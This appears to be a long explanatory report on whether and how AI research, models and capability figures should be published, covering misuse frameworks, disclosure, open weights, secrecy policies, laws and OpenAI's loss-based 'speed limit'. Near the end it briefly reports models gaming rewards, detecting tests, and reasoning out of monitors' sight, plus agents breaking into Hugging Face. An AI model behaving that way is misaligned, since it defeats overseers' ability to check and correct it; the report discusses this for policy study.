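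Defenders also need knowledge that is new to them and that they can use. Whether it then protects anyone depends on three more factors:

- **How many people work on a defence.** A publication may attract researchers and companies who would otherwise have ignored the problem.
- **Whether a defence exists.** Sometimes a small change removes the weakness, or defenders can detect the attack in time to block it. In other cases the weakness is part of how the system works, or the attack is too powerful to stop.
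- **What the defence costs to spread.** A company can fix its own website at once, but the owners of a million locks would each have to replace one.

The attackers who gain most from publication can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the *Goldilocks zone*. The invented figures below illustrate it with each attacker's chance of having a working tool within a year. The gain is the difference, in percentage points, from the chance if nothing were published.

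| Attacker | Nothing published | Paper published | Gain | Paper and finished model published | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 5% | 5 | 60% | 60 |
| Skilled programmer | 10% | 70% | 60 | 90% | 80 |
| Expert team | 90% | 98% | 8 | 100% | 10 |

The paper mainly helps skilled programmers, while the finished model also helps beginners. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even expert teams gain a lot from reading about it. So an insight matters most to strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code to people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights to people who could not pay for the training.

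### A software flaw and a text generator

Suppose one researcher has found a flaw in a web browser that lets a malicious website take over a visitor's computer. The browser's maker can fix the flaw in two weeks. Another researcher has found a method for training a model to write persuasive fake news and comments. Most of the answers in the table follow Shevlane and Dafoe's discussion of similar cases.

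| Factor | Browser flaw | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Quite possibly, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make | Some governments might, but most fraudsters and small groups would not |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if the details include a working attack | With a paper, only if they have skilled staff and computing power; with the weights, much more easily |
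| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because a browser has many hidden flaws | Mostly, because the misuse is obvious and large platforms employ AI researchers |
| Who would work on a defence? | The browser's maker, whose own staff can write the fix | Platforms and researchers, none of whom can solve the whole problem |
| Does a defence exist? | Yes, a patch that removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as detectors and more sceptical readers |
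| What does it cost to spread? | Little, because browsers update themselves | A lot, because many platforms and readers have to change what they do |

The answers differ most in the last two rows. A patch removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, but no comparable fix stops people from believing well-written text.

Even for the browser, publication helps defenders only if the patch comes first. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. People who find flaws therefore usually tell the maker first and allow a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

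During those 90 days, someone else might find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. A rate this low supports waiting, but it weakens one of Shevlane and Dafoe's reasons for thinking that disclosure is safe in computer security. They assumed that attackers would often find a flaw themselves. If attackers rarely do, the case for publishing a flaw depends almost entirely on the patch. The estimate dates from before AI made flaws much easier to find, so the rate may be higher now.

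Patching is also slower than the example assumes. Lbath and colleagues report that in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. AI tools have also added to the work of the people who write patches. According to the security firm Luta Security, by 22 May 2026 open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws found by Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, since Anthropic announced its programme for using the model this way on 7 April.

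Researchers disagree about whether attackers have become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, for flaws that attackers eventually used, the median time from disclosure to the first known attack code fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack. At least part of the fall in the median occurs because slow attackers have not yet had two years to use a flaw disclosed in 2026. A median of zero also means that many attacks began on or before the day of disclosure, and withholding the details would not have prevented the attacks that came before it.

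A freely available detector for machine-written text lets attackers test their text before they use it. In 2019, University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and a detector for its output. When they filtered Grover's articles through the detector and kept those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. The experiment is a poor guide to how well current detectors work, but attackers can still use a detector in this way. Telling readers to be more suspicious may also make them distrust true reports.

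### Why lessons from computer security transfer poorly

OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew comparisons with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, whose team at Salesforce released a similar model, argued that, as in computer security, researchers needed access to such tools to guard against them.

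Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI often exploits the way people deal with one another, which is much harder to change than a line of code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software might detect the fake voice, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and handle false alarms.

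Publishing a flaw can help attackers more than defenders when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete solution he knew of was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would favor attackers even more, because the design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

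Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They had no measurements to support this. AI research is also a very broad category, so whether a workable defence exists is a better guide than whether the research counts as AI. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is more like the browser case than the text generator, because software makers can use it to find flaws and write patches.

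### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers with a risky result should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They deliberately exclude the argument, often used to defend risky publications, that another group will soon publish the same result or that the paper adds little to what is already public. If every group relied on that argument, ten groups with the same result could each publish because the other nine might, even if all ten would have preferred that nobody did.

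The argument that attackers could get a model anyway can also become true because someone acts on it. The Brown students released their copy of GPT-2 partly to show that an attacker could easily build one and that OpenAI's caution was futile, but their release meant that attackers no longer had to build their own.

A paper that adds only a small step can also help attackers once later work builds on it. Some people thought GPT-2 was of little use for propaganda because users could not easily control what it wrote about. Grover and a model from Salesforce soon let users steer the text with details such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the whole line of research it belongs to.

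Their reply is weaker when other groups will not follow the rule. Suppose each group that has a result withholds it with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is about 60% with ten groups and about 21% with thirty. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) describes the same difficulty among companies racing to build advanced AI. With enough companies, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a larger group finds it harder to agree on restraint.

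The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that foreign open-weight models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. Withholding an American model may therefore delay attackers only by the few months it takes those models to catch up. That is long enough for a software maker to write and distribute a patch, but it helps little if a defence takes years to build.

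The delay could be much longer for an insight that few other groups are close to having. A researcher who wants to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice still has to estimate how long others would take to reach the same insight, because a good rule may protect nobody if half the field ignores it. But no such rule can develop if everyone waits for it to be effective before following it.

### Openness and competition

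Bostrom was concerned about competition between developers as well as misuse. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected greater openness to speed up AI research somewhat because groups would duplicate less work, though companies might invest less if they could not keep their discoveries to themselves. Faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner but leave less time to prepare for the dangers. Safety research might also fall behind, because researchers already share much of it and greater openness would speed up other work more. Still, Bostrom thought the effect on speed mattered less than the effect on competition between developers.

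If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined an advanced system that is finished except for six months of safety work. A developer a year ahead could do this work and still lead, but one only two months ahead would have to let a rival pass, and the rival might be less careful. A developer with a small lead could also fall behind by adopting a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable.

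Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by roughly four months, less than the six months in his example. But most of that lead comes from computing power, so publishing less would probably not extend it much.

Openness also makes it less likely that one company or small group will control advanced AI. Bostrom considered this attractive in itself, but he saw two complications:

- Some technologies may make destruction cheap and protection very expensive. The more people have such a technology, the more likely it is that one of them will use it, on purpose or by accident.
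- When everyone has the algorithms, influence depends more on computing power, which governments and rich companies can buy. Publication could therefore strengthen those who are already powerful. If the last missing piece were instead a single clever idea, openness would give small groups a better chance.

Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he also favoured openness about a project's goals. He worried more about sharing code and scientific ideas, mainly in the last stages of a race. A developer could publish freely at first and stop later, but then its early openness would not be a reliable promise to share the benefits. For example, Bostrom described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but by 2023 the company was withholding the design of its main model.

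### The case for openness

In July 2026 some American officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others opposed such limits in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but thought openness might still make AI safer.

One of their reasons was outside checking, since a closed model can fail in ways that only its developer could detect. Bostrom had given a good reason to involve outsiders: developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get less objective feedback on it. They notice at once when a model fails to solve a problem, but a dangerous fault may stay hidden for a long time.

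Open weights also help defenders who cannot get what they need from a closed model. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the closed AI services used in the investigation blocked parts of the work because they could not tell the investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, attributes the account of the blocked work to Nvidia, which has an interest in the conclusion that open weights help defenders.

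The third reason is the concentration of power. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through paid interfaces. (The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the letter.) If one of these providers has a serious fault, raises its prices or withdraws a model, many customers suffer at once. People can also adapt open models for purposes that no large company would pay for. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which also signed the letter, gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language.

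Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter and said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. But he disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while developing and distributing protection would take years. The Wilson Center is less worried, because a biological weapon also takes hands-on skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they disagree about whether attackers could use the information they get from a model. Amodei wants models tested before release to help answer such questions.

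Both sides have money at stake. A Hindustan Times editorial, *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, noted that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build models, and that the rules Amodei prefers favour companies that already have a lot of computing power.

A developer can also help defenders without publishing anything. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American companies so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. The share of flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

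The share fell only because the total number of disclosed flaws rose, while the number that attackers used stayed the same. If attackers use 14 of 1,000 flaws and later 14 of 2,500, for instance, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. Still, the companies disclosed far more flaws without giving attackers more opportunities, which is good for defenders.

It is weaker evidence against openness in general. Anthropic chose who received the model and left out independent researchers as well as Chinese and Russian companies. Mosk also could not see whether users had installed the patches.

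### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe dealt mainly with deliberate misuse. Publication can also lead to accidents, such as a careless laboratory releasing a disease, or a student's computer worm spreading much further than he intended. They suggested applying the same factors to these cases, with careless users in place of attackers. With accidents, though, the developer can often fix the technology itself, so it may make sense to delay publication until then.

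Shevlane and Dafoe also left out harm that happens without an attack or an accident, such as unemployment or an unstable military balance. Nor did they count the general benefits of science, such as economic growth, better medicine and public knowledge of what laboratories are doing. A publication that increases misuse may still do more good than harm. For example, an open model that predicts protein structures might slightly help someone designing a poison but help people developing drugs much more. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors cover only the misuse, so anyone deciding whether to publish has to weigh the medical benefit separately.

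## What rules have been proposed for publishing capability and safety details?

A researcher who decides what to publish one paper at a time has to guess what everyone else will do. Since 2018, developers, non-profit groups and governments have proposed rules that would settle some of these decisions in advance. The rules differ in what a developer discloses, who receives it and how soon. Some restrict the release of details that would help others build stronger models, and others require companies to release information about safety. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies also reveal how far their models have advanced, without explaining how they built them.

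### Releasing a model in steps

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent trial of *staged release*. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it released the four sizes one at a time between February and November, smallest first. Between releases, it looked for misuse and studied the next size. It also gave larger versions early to four research groups, including one at Cornell University and one that studies extremism at the Middlebury Institute.

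Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the model with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest model, because it added little to what people could already download. The Middlebury group showed that users could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable for use on its own. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. It recommended that other developers combine staged release with early sharing with selected partners.

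Nobody can tell whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm. OpenAI would have found little misuse whether staging worked, GPT-2 was of little use to criminals, or criminals hid what they were doing. The Brown students' copy had been online since August, so for the last three months OpenAI controlled only its own version. Staging by size also assumes that people can partly predict a larger model's dangers from a smaller one, which they can't do if a dangerous ability appears suddenly in the larger model.

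### Access without a copy

In 2020, OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-3 by keeping the weights on its own servers, letting customers send text to the model over the internet, and reviewing their planned uses. Toby Shevlane made the general case for this method in *Structured Access* (2022), arguing that developers should allow safe uses while making it hard for outsiders to misuse, change or copy a model.

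A developer can also stage access by recipient instead of by model size, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that the usual paid interfaces gave safety researchers too little access, and suggested a research interface with deeper access, for instance to a model's internal values. Structured access also leaks capabilities, because customers can train their own models on a model's answers, which is called distillation.

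### Review before publication

Both of these methods apply to finished models. A paper can pass on a dangerous method before any model exists, so some groups proposed reviewing research instead. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, went further in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made two recommendations to each of three groups:

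- **Researchers** should disclose more in their papers about possible harm, and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work.
- **Heads of laboratories** should review those consequences early in a project, and praise staff who point out bad ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with the consequences, and set up a separate process for risky papers.

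The advice to start early is probably the most useful, because by the time a paper is ready, its authors have spent months on it and badly want the credit. AI researchers also tend to post papers online before any conference has reviewed them, so a conference can reject a paper it finds too dangerous but cannot keep it private. The six recommendations describe how to reach a decision, not which results to withhold, so two laboratories could follow all of them and still make opposite choices about the same paper.

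### Keeping capability research private

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would publish a result only after deciding that publication was likely to help safety, whereas most researchers publish unless somebody objects. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that work that made AI easier to understand might also make it easier to build. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

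Conjecture, a London start-up, published a more detailed policy in July 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had decided three years earlier not to release his own copy of GPT-2. The policy sorted projects into three levels. Only named individuals could know about a *secret* project, only certain groups about a *private* one, and anyone about a *public* one. Conjecture published the policy so that others could criticise or adopt it.

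Soares also praised larger laboratories for saying less. Writing as So8res after the release of GPT-4, he applauded DeepMind for what he took to be a deliberate choice to avoid hype and to leave some research unpublished. He advised people against doing capability research at all, but those who did it anyway should choose a laboratory that could keep its results private. He was guessing at DeepMind's motives, and he conceded that the company might have attracted less attention simply because it worked less on language models. (The six-month embargo that DeepMind reportedly adopted later fits his advice, though much of its purpose seems to have been commercial.)

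Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. It finished a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it at once.

All these policies depend on someone being able to tell safety research from capability research. Training on human feedback was a safety technique that also helped turn GPT-3 into a product, so the policies would have allowed its publication only if they were interpreted loosely.

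### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can leave mistakes uncorrected. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind retested this and found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind could correct the rule because OpenAI had published it, and DeepMind then published the correction for others to use.

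Soares was sad to see this paper, known as *Chinchilla*, in print. Most researchers saw its publication as science working as it should, but he thought every laboratory that stopped wasting computing power brought disaster closer. Both sides agree that publishing the paper sped up progress, but they disagree about whether that is good.

MIRI's experience shows how withholding research can hurt the organisation that does it. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its main undisclosed line of research had made too little progress and that it was rethinking its strategy. Because the work was unpublished, few outsiders could judge whether the ideas were wrong or only unfinished, and nobody else could continue the work.

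Restricting publication also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations on papers and many want others to be able to check and use their work. DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its tighter rules.

Critics also suspect that companies use safety as an excuse for secrecy. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and hindering reproducible science. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details of GPT-4, so readers could not tell how much each had counted. One fair test is whether a developer will show the details to someone who has to keep them confidential. Doing so would protect the public from misuse as well as withholding them from everyone would, so a company that refuses probably has another reason.

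### Exchange among companies

Developers can share some safety information without publishing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break in or misuse a model; and model abilities that could cause serious harm.

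Sharing information within the Forum suits details that would help attackers if they became public before a fix was ready. If one company finds a prompt that gets past its filters, the same prompt may well work on its rivals' models, and all the companies can fix their models before criminals learn of it. But the agreement is voluntary, and companies outside the Forum, including the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models, get nothing from it. Outsiders also cannot see how much the members share. A company might readily report an attack by a stranger but not a failure that would embarrass it.

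### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make some disclosures compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments then brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

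| | EU Act and Code of Practice | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main safety duties | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California |
| Public | A summary of the training content; where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, summaries of the safety framework and model reports | The safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | The safety framework and similar information about models |
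| Authorities only | The full framework and model reports, technical documents on request, reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of incidents within 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; by the Act's timetable the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

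A *safety framework* here is a document in which a company explains how it tests for severe dangers, what results would make it act, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Both the Californian law and the European code let companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In California, companies must describe what they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state will publish only anonymized summaries of the incident reports.

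None of the three regimes makes a company publish its design, weights or training recipe. The European summary of training content comes closest. In its template, the Commission asks large developers to name their main data sets and the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from. A follower would learn which sites mattered, but not how the developer filtered the pages or in what proportions it mixed them, two of the details the Brown students had to guess. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator, can ask for much more, including how a company trained a model and how much computing and energy it used.

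The American laws may miss some leading models because their coverage depends on the amount of computing used in training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 counts later training as well as pretraining, so whether it covers a particular model depends on what Anthropic included in its figure. If the total is below the threshold, the law does not require a report on that model, however capable it is. Europe's lower threshold would cover more of these models. California's technology department must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

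Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law that goes further than SB 53. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he proposed on 30 November that companies assess risks before they train a model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly, which SB 53 does not require. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and outside experts would work inside each company with the same access as its employees.

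### Publishing a score without the recipe

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It revealed how well each of the company's main models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text at the end of pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that leading laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

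The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss. The tester gives the model text it has not seen in training, notes the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. Suppose the model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%:

- Negative logarithms: 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92
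- Average: 3.22 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

Pachocki's figures come from some of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. A perfect forecast would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki argued that new abilities tend to appear as this number falls, and that nobody can predict which ones. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and he wrote that groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. He expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. The link between the number and new abilities is hard to prove because OpenAI was improving many other things during the same years.

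Readers can infer little about how a model was built from a score of 0.76, because a developer could reach it with a larger network, more text, cleaner text or a better training method. Similarly, rivals learned from OpenAI's demonstration of o1 that a result was possible, but they had to find the method themselves.

Rivals can learn more from a series of scores than from a single one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years had come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and Pachocki attributed the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. A rival deciding whether to put its money into pretraining or post-training can use this information, even though it contains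 no instructions. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come partly from the way OpenAI measured it.

Pachocki wanted the figures to serve as a speed limit. Developers would agree on a first level of loss, or of some combination of measures, and promise not to train a model beyond it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. PYMNTS pointed out that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date.

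### Can laboratories compare their scores?

Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different test texts and train on different data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well but won't necessarily be better at anything else.

They also cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Take an invented passage of 600 bytes that two models predict equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 120:

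| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 130 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Model B | 160 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would make model B illegal but not model A, although neither is better. The last column instead converts the same total to bits and divides it by the length of the passage, which removes the difference. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Manheim still thought it unfair to make other companies explain why a rule needs adjusting.

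Microsoft soon showed that a direct comparison is possible. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use the text, a situation he called a special case. He suggested that other laboratories use bits per byte and new test texts for comparisons. Somebody would have to keep those texts secret from all the developers, since a model trained on them would get a misleadingly good score.

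### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. Mowshowitz had expected it to wait until mid-December, because it had just sold shares to the public and American securities law makes companies cautious about releasing new figures in the weeks after a sale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data.

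His main objection was that loss stays the same during post-training. Pachocki had conceded this point, but Kaplan put numbers on it. Anthropic rates general ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his essay, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
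| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. So a low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

Kaplan also thought developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but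 they might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new training objective, count as cheating. Manheim agreed that a developer could sabotage its own score but thought most other measures were even easier to manipulate.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn rewards without doing the task properly may learn to pursue the rewards instead. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour than smaller ones, but Kaplan warned that this is hard to interpret because the models are also getting better at noticing when they are being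 tested.

However, he gave some support to Pachocki's worry about monitoring. Models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

### Would a limit on loss still help?

Larsen and colleagues, who work on forecasts of AI progress, thought even a simple version of OpenAI's proposal would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied. Their biggest additional worry was that developers would keep finding better training methods during the pause but could not use them in their largest models. Someone could steal or leak these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could jump ahead very quickly. They therefore also wanted limits on research into new pretraining methods. If they are right, limiting what developers train makes it more important to control what they publish, because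 a paper could release several months of saved-up progress at once.

Kaplan proposed to keep sharing loss but also to track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Resident outside auditors would check the figures for models that the public cannot use, and companies would wait a while before using a new model to develop its successor. The proposal would catch progress that loss misses, but it requires more trust in the auditors, because general tests go out of date and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some researchers at Google DeepMind were sceptical for another reason, pointing out that a low loss does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

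No developer has yet agreed to a specific limit in response to the essay. Its clearest effect so far is that Microsoft and Anthropic published figures they had kept private, and other developers can learn something about the competition from each one.

| Proposal | What developers disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A model, in growing sizes | Selected partners, then everyone | Over months, if they find no serious misuse |
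| Structured access | Use of a model, but not its weights | Approved or paying users | While the developer allows it |
| Partnership on AI's review | Research papers, with their likely consequences | Colleagues and reviewers, then everyone | After a review that starts early in the project |
| MIRI's and Conjecture's policies | Only results that staff have cleared | Staff or chosen groups, sometimes everyone | After a decision to release |
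| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Safety research, but generally not capability research | Everyone | No fixed time |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | Member companies | When a member chooses to report them |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety frameworks, model reports and incidents | The AI Office; summaries for the public | Around release, and 2 to 15 days after learning of an incident |
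| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and model reports; incidents | The public; state authorities | By release; from 24 hours to 15 days after an incident |
| OpenAI's common limits | Loss and other measures of progress | Other developers and the public | Before anyone crosses an agreed limit |
| Kaplan's alternative | Loss, general ability, evasion of monitors and the speed-up of AI research | Resident auditors, with some figures public | After training, before the model helps build its successor |
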